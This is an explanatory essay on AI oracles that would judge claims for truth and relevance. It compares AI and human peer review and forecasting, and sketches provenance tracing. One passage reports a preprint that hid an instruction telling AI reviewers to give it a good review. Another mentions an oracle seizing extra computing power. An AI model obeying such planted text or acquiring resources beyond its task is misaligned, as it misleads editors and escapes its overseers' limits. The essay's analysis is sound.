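# AI oracles that sort truth and relevance for people: the appeal and the design problems

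## What a truth-sorting oracle would be and why people want one

A truth-sorting oracle is a proposed AI system that would read far more on a question than any person can, judge which claims were true, and pick out the few that deserve someone's attention. Nobody has built one that people can rely on across subjects, though chatbots and research tools already do parts of the job. The idea comes partly from philosophers and AI researchers who asked how people might get useful answers from a very capable machine without letting it do anything else. It also comes, more recently, from people who worry about the state of public knowledge and have asked whether AI could help repair it.

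Suppose a woman with high cholesterol wants to know whether to give up eggs. A search turns up thousands of documents, including studies that followed people for decades, trials that lasted a few weeks, reviews that egg producers paid for, and newspaper stories about all of these. She has time to read perhaps ten. She would like to hand them all over and ask which claims are true and which few she needs to know.

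The egg question is one of three test cases that the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) chose in 2026 for a competition, with about $200,000 in prizes, to find better ways of building trustworthy knowledge bases with AI. The others are the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, might create a black hole, and the origin of COVID-19, which best shows how hard the work can be. In early 2024, Saar Wilf, founder of Rootclaim, a project that puts probabilities on disputed questions, debated COVID-19's origin with Peter Miller for $100,000. After more than 15 hours of argument, two expert judges ruled decisively that the virus had come from animals. Yet FLF notes that six independent Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave results spanning 23 orders of magnitude.

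That figure looks like a misprint, but the arithmetic behind such analyses makes it easy to reach. A Bayesian analyst starts with odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio (LR) for each piece of evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Two analysts can read the same documents, start from the same odds, and still reach very different conclusions. If they differ by a factor of 200 on each of ten pieces of evidence, their final odds differ by a factor of 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. So a system that has read everything still has to weigh the evidence, which is the harder part of the job.

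### What counts as an oracle

*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), where an oracle is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared oracles with genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for another, and sovereigns, which act on their own in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. Katja Grace summarises that chapter in *Superintelligence 15*.

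Pandemic influenza illustrates the difference between an oracle, a genie and a sovereign. An oracle asked where the next pandemic is likely to start would name a region and give a probability. A genie told to lower the risk there would order the vaccines, arrange the shipping and then stop. A sovereign with public health among its objectives would act on the risk without being asked.

Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as an oracle too, a superhuman one within arithmetic. The example shows that the definition covers only a machine's output, not how much knowledge it has or how it works inside. An oracle might be a tool with no goals, or an agent with its own goals whose makers have confined it to answering.

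Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that a goalless oracle could be very capable. In an old essay that Grace quotes, he argues that a system has to decide how to think, including what to study, which observations matter, and which of the countless possible replies is right. Narrowing down so many options takes a lot of direction, which requires a goal. He thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless to them. Someone who glances at a watch and tells a stranger the time doesn't notice wanting anything, even though it took years of purposeful learning to be able to do that.

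Yudkowsky's point about narrow targets is a good argument against the idea that a system can answer questions without any optimisation. It is weaker as a warning, since a calculator also picks out one right answer from countless wrong ones and nobody fears it. The worrying case, which LessWrong's entry describes, is a system that would acquire things such as more computing power because they would help it answer better. Yudkowsky's point alone cannot settle whether training a system to answer questions would produce that behaviour.

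Restricting a machine to answering questions does not restrict what its answers can bring about. Bostrom observes that each kind of AI could more or less imitate the others. If people build from an oracle's blueprint, the result may be much the same as if a genie had built it.

In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace briefly imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, without trying to bring about any particular outcome. If it produced a ranked and annotated list of claims instead of books, it would be a sorting system, which is an AI system that judges a body of claims or documents for truth and relevance and shows people the result. A truth-sorting oracle is a sorting system that does nothing else.

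The LessWrong entry distinguishes three kinds of oracle: predictors, which take in data and produce probabilities for future data; question-answerers; and advisors, which work out what people ought to do. It acknowledges that the last two can be hard to tell apart, and a truth-sorting oracle falls between them. It answers a question when it judges whether a claim is true, but judging whether the claim deserves attention is a little like giving advice, because it tells readers what they ought to spend time on.

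### Truth and relevance are separate jobs

A large egg contains about six grams of protein, but that fact doesn't help the woman with high cholesterol, who wants to know about her heart. Few statements in her pile could matter more to her than the claim that an egg a day doubles the risk of a heart attack, even if the evidence turns out not to support it. A system that sorted only for truth would give her too many facts like the protein figure, while sorting only for relevance would put the heart attack claim at the top whether or not it was true.

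Unlike truth, relevance depends on who is asking and what they plan to do. The protein content of an egg is the same for everybody, but a bodybuilder planning his meals would want to know it, while someone else could ignore it. FLF makes the same distinction in its instructions to entrants, where the assessment stage covers both what to believe and what to look at next. An answer also has to be usable, which means that it is correct, responds to the question, and makes sense to the asker. This quality is called informative accuracy.

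Judgements of truth are rarely a plain yes or no, so a sorting system would have to attach a degree of confidence to each claim. The system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out to be true. If it gives a set of claims 80% confidence, about 80 in every 100 should be true; if only 60 are, it is overconfident at that level. But a well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. When half the claims in a set are true, a system that gives every claim 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though it rates the true and false claims the same.

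Counting successes requires someone to know which claims were true. The independently established answer against which people score a judgement is called ground truth. For some questions, people only have to wait for it, as when tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might change the ways a society finds things out, explains that ground truth becomes scarcer as forecasts look further ahead. For forecasts about the next day's news, AI systems could write the questions, other systems could answer them, and others could mark the answers once the paper came out. For events more than a year away, developers would have no established answers to train on and would have to fall back on human feedback.

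The origin of COVID-19 poses a different problem. It lies in the past, so there is a correct answer, but the record that would settle it may never turn up. The two judges in the 2024 debate weighed the question carefully, but their verdict is not ground truth, and scoring an oracle against it would measure only whether the oracle agrees with two people.

### What makes the idea attractive

Most of the appeal rests on a view about why good investigations are rare. In FLF's account, diligence, an open mind, and the time to work through a topic's background are more often scarce than brilliance, and AI is well placed to help with all three. No human reads the entire literature on eggs, but an AI could do so without tiring.

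An AI oracle could also be cheaper and faster than human judges. The judges in the COVID-19 debate each received $5,000 for about a hundred hours of work, which produced one verdict on one question. Forethought's essay points out that software can be copied for free, so handing intellectual work to AI could be much cheaper than handing it to people. Running the software over thousands of documents still costs money, but developers pay for the skill once and can then use it on every question, whereas a human panel has to start afresh each time. The essay adds that if developers learn to train AI systems that reliably seek the truth, people could delegate to them with less fear of deception than when delegating to one another.

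An oracle could also help outsiders understand what specialists already know. Physicists are satisfied that the collider at CERN poses no danger, and FLF treats the case as essentially closed. But an outsider would need to learn a lot of physics to see why, and so has to take the conclusion on trust. The competition calls for tools that would show people without that training what the safety argument depends on and where it is most speculative. A system that could do this for any field would let patients, local councillors and journalists follow arguments that only insiders can follow now. It would still miss anything specialists pass on in conversation or in the laboratory without writing it down.

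Two writers have described in more detail what they would want from such a tool, and their descriptions differ. Oliver Sourbut, who helped to set up the FLF competition, imagines an encyclopedia that people could call up on any topic. For every claim, it would show who made it, in what context and on what evidence, along with objections and rival views. This would be too much for anyone to read, so further tools would group similar points, summarise them, and make a decent guess at which ones mattered. Sourbut thinks people could already do all this with enough searching, cross-referencing and chasing of citations, but that it would exhaust them. He does not want the encyclopedia to rule on what is true, because he thinks heavy-handed rulings rarely work. He would rather give people the fullest picture and let the evidence accumulate.

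Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, hopes instead for "AI intellectuals", systems whose strategic judgements people would trust as they now trust the most credible human experts. Someone might ask one, for example, which public companies would do better if they dismissed their chief executives.

So Sourbut's reader gets a map and Gooen's gets a judgement, but the difference narrows as the map grows. If an encyclopedia holds forty thousand claims about eggs and the reader sees twelve, whatever picked the twelve has done much of the judging, even if it never called a claim true or false. The map still gives a suspicious reader a trail to follow back, which a bare judgement does not.

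### From lists of sources to single answers

People have begun to use AI for this kind of work without waiting for either design. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a move from search engines to oracles. A search engine returns a ranked list of sources, and the user compares them and decides which to believe. A chatbot searches, filters and synthesizes in one step and returns a single fluent reply. This saves effort, but Gutoreva and colleagues argue that it also hides how the evidence was chosen and weighed, so users may feel they understand a subject while losing the means to check what they were told.

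This claim is argued rather than measured, and it makes search engines look somewhat better than they are. A ranked list is also a judgement of relevance, and a user who opens only the top result has done little comparing. But the list still shows the other results, so the user can see that they disagree.

In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the institute's annual Digital News Report, says that 10% of survey respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called it their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Around a third of those who use chatbots for news have them help evaluate news sources, for instance by asking how reliable an outlet is. These people are asking for sorting in the full sense, and this use ranks somewhat higher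 in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom or trust in the news tends to be low.

In the same survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the underlying source, according to GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The share among all respondents is just 4%, because only about a tenth of them use chatbots for news. The comparable figure for search engines is 19%. Of those who click through from chatbots, 44% say they do it to verify facts and 43% to look at the source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. These figures are all self-reported, and Ross Arguedas warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better.

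Publishers' traffic is consistent with this but doesn't prove the cause. Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat in Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. The report behind those figures did not attribute the whole decline to AI.

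Like the proposed oracle, current chatbots take a question, draw on more text than the user could read, and give one answer, but they fall short of it in substance. FLF finds that today's deep-research tools, which search and summarise at length, mostly produce documents that suit one investigator's purposes and that others cannot easily combine, extend or defend against a hostile reader. Many of the same models also carry out long tasks as agents, and when they do, they are no longer oracles under the 2012 definition.

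Anyone building a truth-sorting oracle has to settle four questions. The first is how the system should judge a claim when no ground truth is available, and when it should decline to judge. The second is what deserves people's attention, and who decides that. The third is what to reward the system for, given that people will act on its answers, which may change whether those answers come true. The fourth is how people could check the system, and who would set the standards it sorts by.

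## Why a sorting system might be preferred to human evaluators

A journal editor who turns away an AI referee because it makes mistakes still has to send the paper to a person, who makes mistakes too. A sorting system therefore only has to judge better than human evaluators, such as referees, editors and fact-checkers, or improve their judgement when they use it.

Gooen, who argues for AI intellectuals, responds to the complaint that nobody could test whether an AI gives good strategic advice. He replies that people should be just as suspicious of most human advisers. He expects that the best AIs would do poorly on any such test at first, while most prominent humans would refuse to take it. He adds that the commentators his own circle trusts work mainly from public information, so their advantage lies in careful analysis, which software might learn. He can imagine a system about twice as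 good as the best human intellectuals, which people would then consult about what to build next. Gooen offers this as a way to frame the discussion and leaves the hard data for later. His point about testing is fair, but it only lowers the standard an AI must meet, and someone still has to show that an AI meets it.

### Where human evaluation falls short

Reading takes time, and the amount to read keeps growing. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major meeting in the field, received about 15,000 papers for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the organisers needed over 28,000 people to review the 2026 submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before. A pool that large is likely to include less experienced reviewers.

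Busy referees also let through errors that take no expertise to spot. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to articles that do not exist. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had such a reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Anyone could find these errors by looking up each reference, but few people have the time, and Topaz's group used AI to help.

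Mathematicians ran into the same limit in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released what it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought seven of them relevant. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages, overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

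About 42% of the main results in the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

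People still have something to check after a computer verifies a proof in Lean. The computer checks only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

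A machine produced these results, so it would be strange to treat this episode purely as an argument for machines. Still, a number theorist who can study only two or three of them this year would like to know which ones to choose.

More reviewers would ease the shortage of time, but reviewers also disagree with one another. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has measured this disagreement twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately, and the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those of the second.

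| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, mostly because they agreed on what to reject. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for the more prominent presentation slots and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This disagreement matters because a sorting system has to pick out a few things from a great many.

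Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual taste. They modelled each reviewer's score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Reviewers' shared judgement of a paper contributed a variance of 1.28 to the scores, differences in leniency 0.24, and individual opinion 1.27. Once the chairs corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They found a significant correlation among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Reviewers could apparently recognise weak papers but couldn't tell which of the good ones would matter, although citations are a rough guide to quality.

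Reviewers also respond to the name on a paper. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher, and varied which name, if any, appeared on it. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw the junior researcher's name. Hiding names from a machine would prevent this bias, but so does hiding them from human reviewers, which many conferences already do.

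Human evaluators also tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 researchers scored medical research proposals and gave the most novel ones lower marks. An AI trained on human writing might well share this preference.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because the people with a stake in a field are often the ones who understand it. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own areas, and on balance their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias. A machine has no career to protect, so it might offer similar knowledge without the personal stake. But the company that built it still has interests, which would matter a good deal if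 the model judged the company's own manuscripts.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with mechanical prediction long before language models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing trained professionals' judgement with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The formulas usually did as well or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly ahead in between a third and a half of the studies, while experts were clearly ahead in 6 to 16%, depending on the analysis.

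A sorting system might be preferred to human evaluators partly because formulas are consistent. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements of psychiatric patients. The formula used no information the clinician lacked, yet it tended to be slightly more accurate than the clinician because it always weighed the same evidence in the same way. If half of a conference score is one reviewer's private opinion, consistent weighting should improve accuracy there too.

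Meehl also recognized the limits of formulas. A formula may predict very well which evenings a professor goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. An AI that reads the whole file might notice the broken leg, which is an advantage over a formula with five inputs.

The older evidence on formulas also supports AI evaluators less than it seems to. Researchers fitted most of those formulas to known outcomes, such as who had reoffended, but nobody has a comparable list of which papers were valuable. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model may change its verdict when someone rewords the question, and then it loses the consistency that made formulas useful.

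### How AI evaluators have done so far

The largest live test of AI as a referee took place in the second half of 2025, during reviewing for the 2026 AAAI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

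Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria, with their largest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

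The survey drew 5,834 responses from people who chose to answer, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Popularity is also weak evidence of accuracy, so the team had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference and counted how many the review system caught. The full system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single plain prompt. It did best on correctness, at 76%, and worst on significance, at 45%. The stage that dealt only with significance had caught 53%, so the final review left out some problems the system had already found.

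No human reviewers took that test, so it can't show whether the machine does better than people. It also counted catches but not false alarms, so a system that objected to everything would have scored well. And because the AI at AAAI never recommended accepting or rejecting a paper, nobody knows whether it would have chosen a better set of papers than the committees did.

In 2025, ICLR, another machine-learning conference, tried a more modest use of AI, giving some reviewers private feedback on their drafts but leaving the judging to them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) found in *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review* that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews.

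Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between people and AI, because the outcomes eventually become known. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which people and AI systems put probabilities on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI system. The top systems already did better than ordinary members of the public. A straight-line projection showed them matching superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may be smaller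 now.

AI judges also have biases unrelated to quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 chose the same answer only 65% of the time. Some models also favoured longer answers that added nothing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own writing higher than text that people considered equally good.

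All of these models are old, and developers can reduce the order effect by asking twice with the answers swapped. A preference for AI writing would be a bigger problem, because AI now produces so much of what needs judging. But an AI judge can also rate another AI's work harshly. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results in the October release, which another OpenAI model had produced. The response called the result "a serious hallucination", and few readers could have told which model to believe.

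### Ten thousand submissions

A machine can be worse than people at judging each paper and still find more of the good ones, because it can read them all. Suppose 10,000 papers arrive and 100 are valuable. A panel has time to read 2,000, which it picks at random. It catches 70% of the valuable papers it reads and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. A machine reads all 10,000 and catches 60% of the valuable papers, with the same 5% error rate on the rest. On average, the panel would find 14 valuable papers and wrongly pass 99 others, while the machine would find 60 and wrongly pass 495.

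| | Papers read | Valuable papers found | Others wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 2,000 | 14 | 99 |
| Machine alone | 10,000 | 60 | 495 |
| Machine first, then panel | 10,000, then 555 | 42 | about 25 |

The panel's random 2,000 papers contain about 20 valuable ones, of which it finds 14. The machine picks 555 papers, of which 60 are valuable. If the panel then reads those 555, and its errors are independent of the machine's, it keeps 42 of the 60 valuable papers and only about 25 of the other 495. The panel then finds three times as many valuable papers as before while reading far fewer.

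Nearly all of this gain comes from coverage. A machine that caught 14% of the valuable papers would find as many as the panel does alone. If the panel could read all 10,000 papers, it would find 70 valuable ones, more than the machine.

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, gives a general version of this reasoning. Someone screens K records cheaply and then checks at most B of them with care. The most they can learn is roughly

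information gained ≈ I × B × (p + c√(JK/B))

Here, I is how much people learn from checking one informative record, p is the share of records that are informative, J measures how well the screen picks them out, and c is a constant below 1. In the example, p is 1%, so without screening 1% of the papers the panel opens are informative. With the machine's screening, almost 11% are.

Because of the square root, screening four times as many records doubles the bonus from screening, even when the screen is weak, until the checkers are finding something useful every time. When checkers can handle only a tiny fraction of the records, however, a wider screen helps much only if a few records score far above the others. The model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. Lei You is affiliated with CSPaper, which has an AI reviewing tool, though this doesn't affect whether the mathematics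 is right.

The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the machine and the panel make independent errors. If the same polished but empty papers fool both, the panel might read the whole shortlist and catch none of the machine's 495 mistakes.

No person ever sees the 40 valuable papers that the machine rejected, so nobody can notice the mistake. The panel has time to read 1,445 more papers, which it could pick at random from the rejects. It would expect about six of these to be valuable and to recognise four of them. That is few discoveries for so much reading, but the panel would get a rough idea of what the machine was missing.

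### Objections and replies

In the example, a human panel working alone loses 86 valuable papers, more than twice as many as the machine. But it loses most of them by chance, so an unlucky author can submit the paper elsewhere and hope for different readers. A machine that undervalued papers in clumsy English, for example, would reject the same authors every time, and they would have nowhere else to go if many institutions used it. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both chose papers by counting the references. Varied errors can keep one type of paper from being rejected every time.

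One reply is that people repeat their errors too, as the paper with the Nobel laureate's name suggests. A repeated error is also easier to find and correct. Researchers can give a machine the same paper in clumsy and fluent English a thousand times, compare the verdicts and fix the system once, whereas nobody can retrain 28,000 reviewers. This is a good reply if somebody runs the tests. Otherwise, a consistent bias may go unnoticed for longer than inconsistent errors, because no second committee will disagree.

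Authors may also learn to tailor their papers to AI reviewers. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared this, and cruder attempts have already reached print. Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an instruction for AI reviewers to give a preprint a good review, hidden in one of its figures in tiny text that exactly matched the graph's colour. The paper later appeared in a biomechanics journal, but the publisher has now retracted it, Retraction Watch reports.

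Hidden text is the easier problem, since editors can search for it and punish whoever put it there. Authors who learn which phrases and structures score well are harder to deal with. In the example, if they raised the machine's false-pass rate from 5% to 20%, its shortlist would grow to 2,040 papers. The panel could no longer read them all, and fewer than 3% would be valuable.

Authors also write to please human referees, by following fashions and citing people who might review them. But they can't try out forty drafts on a referee before submitting, as they can with a public model. Conferences could limit this by keeping their system private or changing it each year, though that would also make the system harder for outsiders to test.

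Responsibility for errors is another worry. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* ran an editorial by its own editors that cited articles that don't exist. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors for an explanation and retracted the piece when their answers didn't resolve the problem. If a machine wrongly rejects a paper, it is less clear who should explain, because the developer might blame the conference for misusing its product and the conference might blame the developer.

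AAAI avoided this by leaving every decision to people. That works as long as they have time to question the system's verdicts, but an editor who approves hundreds of them in an afternoon is only formally responsible. Human review also lacks accountability, since referees are usually anonymous and rarely have to defend a bad report. Few of them leave a record comparable to the logs AAAI's system kept of every stage of its reviews.

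People may reject a machine even when it outperforms them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In later experiments by the same researchers, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

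This objection concerns how quickly people would adopt a sorting system, not how accurate it would be. Gooen expects trust to come slowly, since most of the public still ignores good human forecasters even though they have proved their worth. Developers can earn some trust by starting with what people can check. According to Infobae, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, given how sceptical mathematicians are of AI.

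### When the comparison favours the machine

A sorting system is easiest to justify when the realistic alternative is that nobody reads the work. Most of the 10,000 submissions were in that position, and so are many of the 722 manuscripts. Even a mediocre system helps with the first pass, provided its shortlist is short enough for people to read and its mistakes differ from theirs. Someone also has to keep checking samples of what it rejects, and authors must not be able to test their work on it repeatedly until it passes.

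Whether a machine is preferable depends as much on the kind of judgement as on the volume. The evidence for machines is strongest where mistakes eventually become apparent, as with a false reference, a faulty calculation or a forecast about next month. It is much weaker where nobody can check the answer, and reviewers at AAAI thought the AI was worst at judging whether a paper was important. A prize committee with thirty good papers has time to read them all and needs to decide which one matters most. It could reasonably have a machine check the equations and then choose the winner itself.

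## How a system judges truth and when it should decline to answer

When a committee has a machine check a paper's equations, it hands over the part that is easiest to judge, because equations, unlike ordinary prose, are already precise. Suppose the woman with high cholesterol asks a sorting system about a sentence from an imaginary newspaper column: "Doctors unfairly demonised eggs for years, but a large study has shown that they don't raise the risk of heart disease, and the official advice will soon change."

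A single verdict doesn't fit a sentence that mixes facts, opinions and predictions. The system has to split the sentence into claims, sort them by type, find evidence, decide how far to trust it, put a probability on each claim and show the reader how it reached that number. A mistake at one stage usually carries through to later ones.

### Splitting a text into claims

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes a design called provenance tracing that would do most of this work. Someone reading a news article or a chatbot's reply could select any claim and see where it came from and how well supported it is. The system would first break the text into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, of which the egg column has at least five. It would then label each claim with its context, whether it is new or repeats another source, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.

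| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors warned against eggs for years | Fact | Old medical advice |
| The warnings were unfair | Opinion | Nothing, though facts bear on it |
| Eggs don't raise the risk of heart disease | Fact | Trials and long-term studies |
| A large study has shown this | Fact | The study itself |
| Official advice will soon change | Prediction | Waiting, once someone fixes a date |

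The columnist may report the study correctly and still be wrong about eggs, so a system that checked only the citation could accept a false claim.

The claim about heart disease is also vague. It could mean that an egg a day is safe for healthy adults, or that any number is safe for anyone. Forethought's best guess for vague claims is to average over the plausible readings, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the system gives the modest reading 60% of the weight and an 80% chance of being true, and the sweeping reading 40% of the weight and a 10% chance. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. That figure is wrong for both readings and would be almost useless to a woman deciding what to eat for breakfast. It would be more useful to give her both readings with a probability for each, even though the answer would be longer.

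### Following the evidence back

Next the system traces each claim's citations back towards their origin, producing a tree of sources. Where a writer has borrowed without citing a source, it estimates the likely link. It scores the sources at each level and adjusts for known conflicts of interest, such as egg producers paying for a review. Public databases would store assessments of commonly cited sources so that nobody has to repeat them, and people could endorse or dispute individual links between sources.

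The tree matters because reports count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Suppose twelve articles report that eggs are harmless, and any one of them alone would double the odds that this is true. If the articles are independent, together they should multiply the odds by 2¹², or 4,096. If all twelve repeat the same press release, the odds should only double.

When citations are circular, there may be no evidence behind a claim. For example, a newspaper takes a figure from an online encyclopedia, and an encyclopedia editor later cites the newspaper article as the source for that figure. A system can detect this loop when both references are explicit, but it may miss one that includes a podcast.

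Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building all this, but warns that errors could accumulate when a model builds on its own earlier judgements. If the model judges each link in a chain of five correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time.

Some people also plant sources. They can publish one story on dozens of sites that never cite each other, so that it looks independently confirmed. Euronews (2025) reported a test of 2025 models in which chatbots including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity repeated a false claim as fact. Several of them linked to sites in the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda.

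Newer systems can still fail while a story is fresh. In October 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI carried a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*. Once the video had been widely debunked, the same tools pointed to professional fact-checkers. Microsoft explained that reliable data was lacking when users first asked. The lack of data accounts for the error, but it was also a good reason for Copilot not to answer.

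Matthew DeVerna and his colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 political claims and had them predict which of six grades the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assigned each one. The models struggled, but carefully chosen evidence can improve their performance, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Somebody still has to choose that evidence. The test also treats PolitiFact's grades as correct, although two careful people could easily disagree about whether a claim is false or only mostly false.

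Even with the right documents, a model may misjudge what they support. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) reports the results of a University College London and UNESCO test of 33 models on climate science. The leading models and the large open ones usually scored about 90% on questions from textbooks and scientific papers. When asked whether scientific evidence supported or refuted a claim, the best models scored about 70% and the worst below 40%. The 70% is the more relevant score for a sorting system, whose main job is weighing evidence. Models could mostly tell whether a single policy, such as a ban on new nuclear plants, would increase or reduce warming, but they did no better than chance on two policies combined.

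Finally, the system shows how it reached its judgment. In Forethought's design, a reader could open the full tree or a one-screen summary of why a claim looks reliable or contested. Current chatbots offer links instead, and the links are often poor. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's top Quebec news every day for a month. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that the chatbots supplied 839 links. Of these, 311 led to an article, and only 142 (about one in six of all the links) led to an article that fully matched the chatbot's summary.

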